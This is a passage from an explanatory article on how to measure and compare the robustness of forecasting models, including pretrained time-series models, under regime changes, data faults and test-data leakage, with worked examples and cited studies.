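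*Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) suggests choosing $\gamma$ by leaving out one environment at a time, such as one year or one region, and taking the value whose largest error on the left-out environments is smallest. If the data are normally distributed, the forecaster can instead choose which percentile of the mean squared error, across values of the anchor, to minimise. For example, $\gamma = 3.84$ minimises the 95th percentile.

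The guarantee covers only shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the data during fitting, as *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) explains. If the anchor is head office's decisions, the guarantee doesn't cover a collapse in local demand. In a second example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shift the hidden variable instead of the input, and the true causal coefficient then forecasts worse than least squares at every size of shift. A larger $\gamma$ increases the error in calm times without covering shifts in other directions.

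### When protection is free

No model can beat the correct one in calm times, so adding any protection to it makes its forecasts less accurate in those times. Most real models are not that good, and changing them can improve accuracy both in calm times and after a change. In the running example, always forecasting 10 gives an error of 1.33 in calm times and 17.33 once the series has settled around 14. Forecasting the last period's value also gives an error of 1.33 in calm times, so switching to it loses no accuracy then.

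Similarly, the Kalman filter forecast French electricity demand more accurately than the fixed model both before and during the lockdown, probably because demand had been drifting all along and the fixed model was already slightly out of date. New information can also help both before and after a change. A forecaster who knows when a factory will open can change the mean on that day without losing accuracy in calm times.

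More data from calm times can't remove the trade-off. Poudel proves this with two hypothetical worlds that look identical in calm times, but where the right prediction during a crisis in one is wrong in the other. A forecaster who has seen only calm data can't tell which world this is, so any rule will get at least half of its crisis predictions wrong in one of them. If a crisis has a 10% chance of starting in the next period, that adds at least 5 percentage points to the error rate in that world. This minimum shrinks only when the data include crises.

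Data from past crises may still not show how much protection to build into a model. Poudel tested the theory on 25 years of stock indices from around the world. The predicted loss of accuracy matched the actual loss fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but only when Poudel calculated the prediction from the share of crises that actually followed. An estimate based only on past data, which showed what crises looked like but not when they would come, had no significant correlation with the actual loss.

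### Smoother forecasts for shops

Some kinds of protection reduce accuracy very little in calm times, but they may protect against something other than change. Shops and warehouses use demand forecasts to plan orders, staff and transport, and they may have to keep changing those plans if the forecasts jump around from day to day. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting*, tried to make such forecasts smoother without making them much less accurate. They used up to 4,000 series of daily sales, each for one product in one Walmart store. During fitting, they added a penalty to the squared error, equal to 0.05 times the average change in the forecast from one day to the next.

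The penalized model's forecasts moved 6.7% to 7.7% less from day to day than a standard model's, and its typical error was at most 0.72% higher. Other changes to the model caused part of that increase, since a version without the penalty was also slightly less accurate at two of the three sample sizes. Smoothing the forecasts after fitting roughly halved their movement but raised the typical error by 1.7% to 2.3%. The penalty's larger drawback was computing time, as the whole procedure took 4 to 10 times as long as the standard model.

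This kind of stability is different from robustness to regime change. Li and colleagues measured how much forecasts for neighbouring dates differ. They didn't test what happens when demand shifts permanently, how much the forecast for a given date changes as that date approaches, or whether shops have fewer empty shelves. A forecaster who always forecasts 10 has perfectly smooth forecasts, but they are too low by 4 on average after the mean jumps to 14.

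Smoothing can even make a forecaster less robust. Averaging each "same as last period" forecast with the previous period's smoothed forecast gives the exponential smoothing in the first table. This reduces the error in calm times from 1.33 to 1.19, but each jump adds more than twice as much error.

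## How is the robustness of a forecaster measured?

People usually compare forecasters by their average error over a test period, but two forecasters with the same average can perform very differently when the system changes. In the running example, suppose the mean jumps from 10 to 14 once in 104 periods, and somebody corrects the old model ten periods later. Over all 104 periods, the old model and the "same as last period" forecast both have a mean squared error of 1.38, but in the ten periods after the jump, the old model has an error of 5 and the "same as last period" forecast has an error of 1.87. Measuring robustness means looking at those ten periods separately, which is difficult.

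### Traffic forecasts split by regime

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested three pretrained forecasting models on freeway speeds. Such models learn from many time series and then forecast new ones without refitting. The data were five-minute readings from often-congested roads in Los Angeles in 2012 and the San Francisco Bay Area in 2017. Wang and colleagues called a forecast period free-flowing if the speed stayed above 55 miles per hour, congested if it stayed below 25, and a transition otherwise. They also included a simple historical baseline, which looks up the speeds the same sensor recorded after past readings similar to the current one.

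The table shows the results for the Bay Area, one hour ahead.

| Forecaster | Average error, all periods (mph) | Average error, transitions (mph) | Coverage of 90% intervals, transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-T5 | 3.07 | 11.04 | 65.0% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 3.04 | 11.11 | 54.9% |
| Moirai | 3.09 | 11.33 | 71.6% |
| Historical baseline | 3.11 | 11.05 | 81.7% |

The overall error is only about 3 mph because traffic flows freely most of the time. In transitions, the error is about 11 mph for all four forecasters, including the baseline, so it probably reflects the difficulty of the problem rather than a weakness in the models. But the baseline's prediction intervals cover far more of the outcomes than those of the other three.

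Wang and colleagues blame the shape of the forecasts. When a road is close to its capacity, traffic either keeps moving at around 65 mph or slows to around 15 mph. The models centre their intervals between the two, on speeds that seldom last. Adaptive conformal inference, which widens intervals after misses, raised coverage in transitions by at most about 3 percentage points. Replacing some of Chronos-Bolt's simulated outcomes with draws from the historical record raised its coverage from 54.9% to 71.2%, but corrections of this kind made the intervals roughly 50% to 80% wider.

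The baseline is not a better forecaster in general. In Los Angeles its average error was 12.9 mph, compared with about 6 mph for the pretrained models, and its coverage in transitions was only slightly better than Moirai's. In *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting* (2026), the intervals of a newer model, Chronos-2, generally had about the right coverage. But that coverage is averaged over whole datasets, so it could hide the same weakness in transitions.

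### Before and after

The most direct test of robustness is to fit a model to data from before a change and test it on data from afterwards. This test uses a real change, but only one, so a tester can't find out how well the model would have performed if the change had been twice as large. The result also depends heavily on the test dates, as it did for the French electricity model.

Dividing the error after the change by the error before it can give a misleading summary of such a test. The ratio can make a model look robust because it was inaccurate to begin with, like the French model that used only past demand. It can also make an improved model look less robust. If a modeller halves a forecaster's error in calm times from 2% to 1% and leaves its error in a crisis at 4%, the ratio rises from 2 to 4.

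Measures of how evenly a model performs have the same weakness. In *Beyond Model Ranking*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of retail demand, where many products sell nothing on most days and a lot on a few. Models fitted to minimise squared error predicted too much demand for products with many zero-sales days, and models fitted to minimise absolute error predicted too little. To detect such problems, Nie, Xu and colleagues subtract the overall bias from the bias in each group of products and combine the differences into one number. A forecaster that is 30% too high for every product scores zero, the best possible result. In their tests, a simple rule of thumb had nearly the same bias in every group but the worst accuracy, so they report accuracy alongside the measure.

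Another option is to report the error in the worst regime. This corresponds to the worst-case risk defined at the start, with the observed regimes as the set of conditions. It doesn't cover regimes missing from the data, and the worst regime often has few observations. If twenty regimes are equally hard, the largest measured error will typically be almost two standard errors too high by chance.

Time to recover is the number of periods until the error is back within some tolerance. If the tolerance in the running example is an average miss of less than 0.5, intercept correction recovers in the second period after the jump, the "same as last period" forecast in the fourth and exponential smoothing in the sixth. The old model never recovers. In real data, noise hides these averages, so a tester has to average over many series or many days. The system being forecast may also recover by itself.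 The fixed French model became more accurate after the first month of lockdown without any adaptation, so adaptation explains only part of the other models' improvement. Comparing them with the fixed model shows how much it explains.

### Testing for a breakdown

Errors vary by chance, so a rise in them may mean nothing. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, proposed a test for this. They define a forecast breakdown as performance on new data that is significantly worse than on the fitting data. For each new forecast, they calculate a surprise loss,

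$$SL_t = L_t - \bar{L},$$

where $L_t$ is the forecast's loss, such as its squared error, and $\bar{L}$ is the average loss on the data used for fitting. They then divide the average surprise loss by its standard error. A result above 1.64 indicates a breakdown, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Overfitting can also cause a surprise loss. It adds about $2\sigma^2 k/m$ to the average surprise loss of a linear model with $k$ adjustable numbers, $m$ observations and noise variance $\sigma^2$. With 20 adjustable numbers, 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, that is 0.4, close to the gap between 0.8 and 1.25 in the section on overfitting. Giacomini and Rossi subtract this amount, so the rest should come from a change in the system.

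The test works best when forecasts stay worse for much of the test period. Suppose the old model in the running example was estimated on 100 periods of data and tested on the next 100, and the jump affects only the last ten. The surprise loss averages 4 in those ten periods but 0.4 over the whole test, and the test statistic will typically be about 1.3. The test will therefore usually miss the jump, even though it multiplied the squared error by five. Several changes can also offset one another and leave the average looking normal, as *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) notes. It proposes requiring a model's performance to match its past record in every part of the test period.

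Giacomini and Rossi applied their test to Phillips curve forecasts of US inflation. Using only figures available at the time, they found strong evidence of a breakdown in forecasts made one year ahead, but little in those made three months ahead. The surprise losses were related to inflation's volatility and to how the Federal Reserve set interest rates, which fits the Lucas critique.

A breakdown doesn't necessarily mean that the model needs replacing. If the noise has become larger, the old central forecast may still be the best available, although its intervals will be too narrow. The test can't distinguish this from a shift in the mean. A model that passes the test may also have broken down. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy*, note that the usual tests are designed so strictly to avoid false alarms that they often miss breakdowns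 in small samples. A missed breakdown can do a central bank more harm than a false alarm, so the paper's method takes that harm into account when setting the threshold.

### When the better forecaster changes

Comparing two forecasters raises a similar problem. The old model's squared error averages 0.33 lower than the crude forecast's over 94 of the 104 periods described at the start of this section, and 3.13 higher over the other ten. The standard comparison, the Diebold–Mariano test, divides the average difference in loss by its standard error. Because the differences cancel, the test would typically show no difference between the two forecasters.

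*Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2024) describes a fluctuation test that Giacomini and Rossi proposed for such cases in 2010. The test calculates the average difference over a moving window and uses the largest value, positive or negative. The largest of many averages tends to be big by chance, so the threshold is higher than for a single test. The user also has to choose the window's length. A window as short as a tenth of the test period makes the false alarm rate unreliable, and a long one mixes the crisis with calm periods. The test therefore suits slow changes, or long spells in which one forecaster is ahead, better than a jump that is corrected within ten periods.

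Both tests can fail to detect a difference between forecasters that comes from a very large, very short crisis. Suppose one forecaster does better by a huge amount $D$ in one period out of $T$, and the two perform almost equally in the rest. The average difference is about $D/T$, but that one period also dominates the standard error, which is therefore about $D/T$ too. The ratio of the two is about 1 however large $D$ is, which is not statistically significant.

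Iacone and colleagues found this in practice when they compared professional forecasters' estimates of current US GDP growth with a naive benchmark. Both tests favoured the professionals when the pandemic quarters were left out, but not when they were included. Iacone and colleagues recommend keeping such quarters out of the average. If the date of the crisis is known, they test the crisis period separately by checking whether the difference in loss is extreme compared with those in ordinary periods.

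### Scores for probability forecasts

Statisticians use proper scores to measure how well a forecaster states uncertainty, which none of the measures above does. Coverage does so only in part, because anyone can achieve high coverage with very wide intervals. With a proper score, a forecaster gets the best result, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. Lower is better for all the scores below.

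The Brier score is for events that either happen or don't. If the forecast probability is $p$, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is $(p-o)^2$. For a quantity such as temperature, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\big)^2\, dz.$$

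Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, $x$ is the actual outcome, and $\mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}$ is 1 if $x$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error. The simplest threshold-weighted CRPS starts the integral at a chosen threshold instead of minus infinity, so it scores only the part of the forecast that concerns extremes.

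An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts that together represent the range of possible outcomes. If the forecasts in the set are 37, 38, 39 and 41 °C and the local record is 40 °C, the forecast probability of a new record is 25%.

| Score | If the outcome is 38 °C | If the outcome is 42 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for a new record | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| CRPS | 0.44 | 2.44 |
| CRPS above 40 °C only | 0.06 | 1.56 |

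For an outcome of 42, the forecast probability of staying at or below $z$ should be zero for every $z$ below 42. It is instead 0.25 between 37 and 38, 0.5 between 38 and 39, 0.75 between 39 and 41, and 1 between 41 and 42. Squaring each probability, multiplying by the width of its interval and adding the results gives 0.0625 + 0.25 + 1.125 + 1 = 2.44. Only 0.5625 + 1 = 1.56 of that lies above the record.

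The threshold-weighted score is above zero when the outcome is 38, because the forecast gave some probability to a record that didn't happen. This penalty for false alarms keeps the score proper. But the score ignores differences between forecasts that lie wholly below the threshold, so testers need the ordinary CRPS as well. In simulations in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015), tests based on weighted scores were generally no better than tests based on ordinary scores at telling a good forecast from a bad one.

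### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues show that if forecasters know they will be judged only on disasters, such as financial crises or deadly storms, their best strategy is to predict disaster all the time, and an honest forecaster will look incompetent. They call this the forecaster's dilemma. Judging forecasters this way seems natural because disasters are the events that matter, and people ask afterward who predicted them.

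Suppose a heat record falls on one day in four during a season. An honest forecaster gives a probability of 25% every day, and an alarmist gives 90%. On the days when a record falls, the honest forecaster's Brier score is 0.56 and the alarmist's is 0.01. Over all days, the honest forecaster scores 0.19 and the alarmist 0.61. The Brier score is proper, but discarding the days without a record makes it improper.

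The same thing happens to forecasts of a single value, even if nobody is exaggerating. Suppose the daily high is 30 °C plus a part that forecasters can predict and a part that they can't. Both parts are normally distributed around zero with the same variance. The ideal forecast is 30 plus the predictable part. On days that reach 36, the two parts add up to 6, and because they vary equally, each contributes 3 on average. The ideal forecast for those days therefore averaged 33, which is 3 too low. For days that reach 40 it averaged 35, which is 5 too low. In general, if the outcome is $d$ above the mean, the ideal forecast is on average only

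$$d \cdot \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_U^2}$$

above it, where $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_U^2$ are the variances of the predictable and unpredictable parts. With equal variances, the forecast falls short by half of $d$, so the shortfall grows with the extreme.

Even the best forecasts possible from the available information can be too low on the hottest days. Someone who looked only at those days might conclude that the forecaster can't handle extremes, a mistake that is part of the dispute over AI forecasts of record-breaking weather. The shortfall disappears if we group days by what was forecast instead of by what happened. Across all the days with a forecast of 35, the average high is 35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop manager who checks the demand forecast for strawberries only when they have sold out by midday. The forecast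 will seem too low to the manager even if it is well calibrated.

Lerch and colleagues simulated a case in which a third of the variance was predictable, and compared the ideal forecast with one that was always too high by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome. The mean squared error over all outcomes was 0.67 for the ideal forecast and 6.96 for the exaggerated one. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. The ideal forecast again scored better on the threshold-weighted CRPS, calculated over all outcomes. This reversal on extreme outcomes mostly disappears when forecasters can predict nearly all of the variation, because an extreme outcome is then seldom a surprise.

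The traffic study is open to this objection too, because Wang and colleagues sorted periods by the speeds that followed. Something unexpected often happens during a transition, so even perfect intervals might cover less than 90% of transitions. The historical baseline covered 82%, which gives a rough idea of how much less. But Chronos-Bolt covered only 55%. Its coverage was close to 90% in free flow and lower in congestion, so neither offset the shortfall in transitions, and its intervals were too narrow on average. A cleaner test would sort periods by what was known when the forecast was made, such as the current speed and the time of day.

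### Stress tests built from scenarios

All the tests so far depend on changes that have already happened. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) argue in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* that testers should also construct changes themselves. Researchers often check robustness by adding random noise to the inputs or deleting values at random, but noise that is independent from one reading to the next can't reproduce the structure of real failures, in which several things can go wrong at once. When Winter Storm Uri hit Texas in February 2021, for example, heating demand reached a record while power plants froze and sensors failed together.

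In their proposal, a tester takes a real or simulated series and alters it according to a stated scenario, such as "demand rises by 20% for three days and a third of the sensors stop reporting". The tester repeats this at several levels of severity and publishes the size, duration and other settings with the results. In the running example, jumps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 would give the old model mean squared errors of 1.25, 2, 5 and 17, while the "same as last period" forecast would stay at 1.33 once the series had settled. The old model is therefore the better choice for a jump of 1 but not for the larger jumps. A historical record with a single jump of 4 would allow this comparison only at that size.

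Zhao and colleagues want every set of tests to include temporary events in a single series, broken relations between series that each look normal, lasting regime changes combined with missing data, and failures that spread from one part of a system to another. They also want measures of when errors occur, including time to recover. They argue for such tests but don't report results from any.

Constructed tests have a particular advantage for pretrained models. People outside the developer may not know whether a public test series was in the training data, so a good result could partly reflect memorization. An altered series is new to the model even if it was trained on the original. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) uses a related method, strengthening the trend or seasonal pattern in a real series by random amounts.

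One objection is that invented crises are less realistic than real ones. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) instead collected real heat waves, freezes, storms and other events from 2020 to 2024 for *Extreme Weather Bench*. For some kinds of event they added marginal cases, so that a model can't gain an advantage by always forecasting disaster. Zhao and colleagues reply that well-documented disasters are too rare to test a model thoroughly, and that a constructed scenario is realistic enough if it preserves the structure of real failures. Researchers can use each method to check the other, since a model's results on a constructed cold spell should resemble its results on a real one.

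Modellers may also tune their models to the published scenarios. Zhao and colleagues suggest keeping some combinations of settings secret, which makes it harder to memorise particular tests but does less to stop modellers neglecting whole kinds of change. Guarding against recording errors, for example, can make a model worse after a shift in the mean (see the section on costs). The model that scores best on tests with many recording errors and no shifts could therefore be less robust in use than the models it beat.

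The most serious limitation is that designers can only test what they imagine. Zhao and colleagues concede that their kinds of failure don't cover everything. The limitation is somewhat less severe than it sounds, because a forecasting model receives only data, so a tester doesn't have to guess the cause of a change. Someone who didn't foresee a lockdown could still have tested the French model on weekdays with a Saturday's demand curve, and would have learned much of what the lockdown later revealed.

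However, the tester has to decide how the outcome would behave. To test an electricity demand model at 45 °C in a city that has never been hotter than 40 °C, the tester must assume how much electricity people would use for cooling at 45 °C. If that assumption is wrong, a model can pass the test and still fail when the city reaches that temperature.

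## Do the most accurate forecasters also hold up best under change?

The most accurate forecasters sometimes hold up best under change, but accuracy in calm times doesn't reliably predict accuracy after a change, and the answer depends heavily on how a test measures robustness. A model that captures how a system works might do well in any conditions, but a model tuned to one regime may rely on features of that regime that later disappear. In the running example, the correct model is the most accurate until the mean jumps, after which a crude rule is more accurate.

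### Evidence from image recognition

The best-known evidence that accuracy carries over to new conditions comes from image classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many classifiers on familiar kinds of images and on images from different conditions, including satellite and wildlife photographs. The models that did best on the familiar images usually did best on the others too, whatever their design or amount of training data. The correlation was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for pictures of tissue samples.

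Later researchers found cases where the relation reverses. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) describes a set of 1,000 correctly labelled images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse. The researchers built the set to produce this effect, so it shows that a reversal is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies conditions under which models that are more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate on new data. In one experiment, models learned to recognise handwritten digits from images in which colour was a weak clue to the answer and some labels were wrong. In the new test images, the labels were correct and colour was an even weaker clue. When few training labels were wrong, the models that were more accurate on data like the training data were also more accurate on the new images, but when many were wrong,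 they were less accurate. In a similar experiment with satellite images, the usual positive relation returned when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels, which suggests that overfitting is part of the cause.

These results are only weak evidence about forecasting, because the relation between image and label mostly stays the same when conditions change. A photograph of a zebra still shows a zebra if it is taken with a different camera. During the French lockdown, however, the relation between the inputs and electricity demand changed.

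### Twenty-one forecasters with faulty data

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, ran a scenario-based stress test of the kind described in the previous section on 21 forecasting models. They used six datasets, five about electricity and one about weather. Each model forecast the next 96 values from the previous 336, once with the real history and once with an altered one. The researchers altered the history with four kinds of fault at five levels of severity, and placed each fault where it was likely to affect the forecast most.

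| Fault | What happens to the history | Median rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Mistimed shock | A brief event appears, with its timing distorted | about 4% |
| Broken relations | Series that normally move together respond differently to a shared event | about 0.1% |
| Regime change with gaps | The trend, level and seasonal pattern change, and blocks of readings go missing | about 18,000% |
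| Spreading sensor failure | One sensor fails, and the error spreads to related series and causes gaps | about 1,400% |

A fault multiplied a model's error by ten or more in 884 cases, all from the last two kinds of fault.

Zhao and colleagues then ranked the models twice, by their error on clean data and by their median percentage rise in error. The rank correlation between the two was −0.544, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 exactly opposite ones. iTransformer fell from third place on clean data to last for robustness, and the pretrained model TimesFM fell from second to 18th. Three older kinds of neural network, TCN, LSTM and GRU, took the top three places for robustness but ranked 16th, 14th and 12th on clean data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that choosing the most accurate model on clean data can be worse than choosing at random.

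### What the percentages hide

A model that was inaccurate to begin with can look robust when the rise in its error is measured as a percentage. The average errors show how much this matters here.

| Model | Error, clean data | Error, faulty data | Rank, clean data | Rank, robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.45 | 21.6 | 1 | 7 |
| TimesFM | 0.52 | 162.7 | 2 | 18 |
| iTransformer | 0.53 | 83.2 | 3 | 21 |
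| GRU | 0.68 | 0.78 | 12 | 3 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.78 | 14 | 2 |
| Repeat the last value | 1.24 | 129.5 | 21 | 4 |

Repeating the last value was the least accurate method on clean data, but it ranked fourth for robustness. Its error on faulty data was over 50% higher than that of iTransformer, which ranked last for robustness. N-BEATS was the most accurate model on clean data and had the fourth-lowest error on faulty data.

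Ranking all 21 models by their average error on faulty data, instead of by the percentage rise in their error, changes the correlation with accuracy on clean data from −0.544 to about 0.05. Clean accuracy still doesn't predict how well a model performs on faulty data, but the claim that more accurate models are generally more fragile no longer holds.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small starting error can inflate the percentages. They use the median because a few extreme cases dominate the average. But half of their tests used faults that hardly affected any model, so a model's median lies near the boundary between the harmless tests and the harmful ones and barely reflects how bad the worst failures are.

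They also report the correlation between models' rankings on clean and faulty data for each kind of fault. It is 0.93 for mistimed shocks, 0.95 for broken relations, 0.03 for regime changes with gaps and 0.06 for spreading sensor failures. Accuracy on clean data predicted performance very well under the two mild kinds of fault, but hardly at all under the two severe ones.

The three pretrained models did badly by either measure. Their average errors on faulty data, from 153 to 166, were the highest of all. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models rely on patterns learned in training, such as regular cycles, and that the faults destroy those patterns. But repeating the last value involves no training and still gave an error of 129.5. Much of the pretrained models' error may therefore come from following the altered history.

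### A regime change only in the data

This test adds faults only to the history. The models still have to forecast the original future, even in the "regime change" tests. There, a new trend appears in the recorded data but the underlying system does not change, so a model that follows the trend scores worse.

In the running example, suppose the recorded values move up by 4, perhaps because of a faulty sensor, while the true series stays around 10. The table compares the mean squared forecast errors in this case with those for a real jump from 10 to 14, after the series has settled.

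| Forecaster | No change | False jump in the records | Real jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 17.33 |
| Old model | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Same as last period | 1.33 | 17.33 | 1.33 |

The forecaster who ignores the data is the most robust to the false jump and the least robust to the real one, and the reverse is true of the forecaster who repeats the last value. The first few readings after a real jump look just like those after a false one, so no method that uses only this series can do well in both cases from the start.

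This may partly explain why LSTM and GRU did so well. The internal values of these networks stay within fixed limits, so even an enormous input can change the forecast only by a limited amount. This limit helps if the input is wrong, but it could also keep the networks from following a large real change. *TS-Fault* is good evidence about how forecasters respond to bad data, but it doesn't show which would recover best from a lockdown or a financial crisis.

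### How pretrained forecasting models work

A forecasting model pretrained on series from many fields needs only the recent history of a new series to forecast it. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual steps in *Beyond Accuracy*. The model cuts the history into short stretches called patches, so 512 hourly readings might become 16 patches of 32. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and combines these lists in a neural network, usually a transformer, as in language models. A final layer turns the result into a range of possible outcomes, often given as quantiles. The 10% quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below. To forecast further ahead than the network can in one pass, many models add their own forecasts to the history and continue from there.

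Such a model might cope well with change for two reasons. Its training data contain many regimes and many jumps, so it may have learned how series tend to behave after a jump. Its forecasts also depend on recent data rather than on a mean estimated from one series years ago. If a series that used to average 10 has settled around 14, the model needn't forecast a return to 10.

But it can't adjust to a jump until the jump appears in the history, and for a while afterwards that history mixes the old regime with the new. Patterns from other fields can also lead to bad forecasts. *Does Cross-Domain Pre-Training Truly Help Time-Series Foundation Models?* reports that training on several fields improves forecasts in some and makes them much worse in others, because the fields differ in how often data arrive and how the series develop.

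### When the test data are in the training data

Testing a pretrained model is difficult because its developers may have trained it on the test data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the datasets behind 22 models published up to January 2026. Only 6% of the 401 datasets they found had never been in any model's training data. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used to test their models.

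These overlaps are hard to spot because people rename, rescale and resample datasets. One well-known electricity dataset goes by three names, and another is a subset of the Australian data with every value divided by 1,000. A model pretrained on a dataset hasn't necessarily memorised it, but Meyer and colleagues cite cases in which leakage improved test scores by more than 50%.

Information can also leak between different series from the same period. A model trained on German share prices from 2020 can use the shape of the COVID-19 crash to forecast American share prices from the same months. Meyer and colleagues tested this by training two versions of a small transformer from scratch and having both forecast the American S&P 500 index in 2020, which neither had trained on. The training data included seven other stock indices, among them the German DAX and the American Dow Jones, up to the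 end of 2019 for one version and the end of 2020 for the other.

Up to the start of May, the average error was 217 points without the 2020 data and 190 with them, about 12% lower. The version with the 2020 data did better in eight of ten runs. After that, the two versions had almost the same average error. Observations that overlapped with the test period made up less than 1% of the training data.

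This is a particular problem for tests of robustness because they often use famous crises. The pandemic was unforeseen for the French demand model, whose data ended in 2019, but not for a network trained on data from 2020, even if none of that data covered French electricity.

### Tests on data from after the models' release

One solution is to test models only on data that didn't exist when their developers released them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, did this with 13 forecasters, six of them pretrained. Each received data up to the end of 2025 and forecast what came next. The researchers divided the series into seven groups and counted a pretrained model as the winner in five.

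The gains varied widely. For weekly Wikipedia page views, the best pretrained model's average error was 28% lower than the best classical method's. For hourly weather, it was 12% lower than the best classical method's, but only 5% lower than that of N-BEATS, a network fitted to those series. For electricity, the classical method Theta ranked first, statistically tied with the leading pretrained models. For exchange rates, the differences among all 13 methods, including a rule that repeats the value from a week earlier, were not statistically significant.

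Even this test may favour the pretrained models, which gained most on Wikipedia page views. TimesFM's developers describe page views as the bulk of its training data. On these series, TimesFM's versions ranked about 0.53 places above the Chronos models on average, compared with 0.09 places elsewhere. Moghadasi and Ghaderi argue that a model trained on years of page views has learned how they behave, and that a later test date doesn't remove this advantage. This helps somebody forecasting page views, but it is little evidence of how the model would do in an unfamiliar field.

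All the forecasts start on 1 January 2026, and the hourly ones cover only two days, so the electricity result comes from 46 Danish series over New Year's Day and the day after. The test measures how well the models forecast new data, but it wasn't designed to include a regime change.

A smaller test used the electricity consumption of a single home. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, refitted TimesFM, which has 500 million parameters, to the home's daily data and trained a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters from scratch. Forecasting 128 days ahead, the small network had an average error of 4.28 and TimesFM one of 4.49. Karaouli and colleagues take this as evidence that a small specialised model can beat a large general one. But in their own results, another pretrained model, TiRex, had an error of 3.78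 without refitting, with the same amount of history and the same horizon. If the test days were also the same, a pretrained model did best. One home is too small a sample to settle the question.

### Electricity prices in calm times and during spikes

Electricity prices are a harder test because they can multiply within hours or fall below zero. In *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Pan and Ezzat (2026) tested four pretrained models and many others on prices from 2025. They counted the highest 5% and the lowest 5% of prices as spikes. The table shows some of the average errors.

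| Forecaster | Calm periods | Spikes | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Chronos-2 and CING-LEAR | 3.56 | 7.22 | 103% |
| Chronos-2, with outside information | 3.71 | 7.69 | 108% |
| CING-LEAR, a specialised price model | 3.82 | 7.62 | 99% |
| Chronos-2, past prices only | 4.17 | 9.50 | 128% |
| TFT, a network fitted to this market | 7.71 | 8.97 | 16% |
| DLinear, a simple fitted model | 9.54 | 10.44 | 9% |

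DLinear had the smallest percentage rise, but its forecasts were worse than those of Chronos-2 and CING-LEAR in both conditions. Pan and Ezzat warn against reading a small rise as a sign of strength.

These results depend heavily on the choice of measure. Across the 20 individual forecasters, the rank correlation between calm-time accuracy and a small percentage rise in error is about −0.66, even more negative than the one in *TS-Fault*. But the correlation between accuracy in calm times and accuracy during spikes is about +0.53, so the more accurate forecasters in this market tended to stay more accurate when prices were extreme.

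Outside information, such as demand and fuel prices, helped more than pretraining alone. Without this information, Chronos-2 had a slightly higher overall error (4.70) than a standard statistical model that used it (4.64). The best forecasts came from averaging Chronos-2 with CING-LEAR, which Ezzat helped develop. The two models probably make partly different mistakes.

Pan and Ezzat also tested the models on a 2014 forecasting competition. The pretrained model Toto did best of the four there, placing eighth overall, but did worse than Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS on the 2025 prices. Leakage of the older data into Toto's training data could explain the change in ranking, but so could differences between the markets.

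Pan and Ezzat sorted periods by the prices that followed, so even ideal forecasts would look worse during spikes, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Spikes are also brief, so these results provide little evidence about how forecasts hold up under a lasting change in the market.

### Stated uncertainty

Adler and colleagues measured how well calibrated five pretrained models are. If a well-calibrated model gives a 10% chance that demand will stay below some value, that should happen about 10% of the time. On five of six datasets, the average gap between the predicted and actual shares was close to 5 percentage points or less. The pretrained models were generally better calibrated than ARIMA, a standard statistical method, and N-BEATS, which both tended to give intervals that were too wide. All the forecasters were overconfident on monthly patent counts. Pretrained models that made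 long forecasts by feeding their own forecasts back in as input were also overconfident.

These averages cover whole test periods, so they could hide failures like those in the traffic study. Adler and colleagues leave the effect of distribution shift to future work.

### A sceptic and the developers

In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (Hyndman, 2026), the forecasting researcher Rob Hyndman says that pretrained models have changed how people produce forecasts but have not yet been shown to improve accuracy in general. An organisation can use them to forecast many series without building a model for each. But Hyndman, citing a review by Christoph Bergmeir, says that papers often compare them with poorly tuned statistical methods. Hyndman advises organisations to test the models on their own data and to weigh the computing cost, since a small gain in accuracy may not justify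 it.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results answer part of this criticism. They used standard implementations of the statistical methods, and pretrained models still won five of the seven groups. However, they didn't test combinations of statistical methods, which Hyndman also recommends comparing against.

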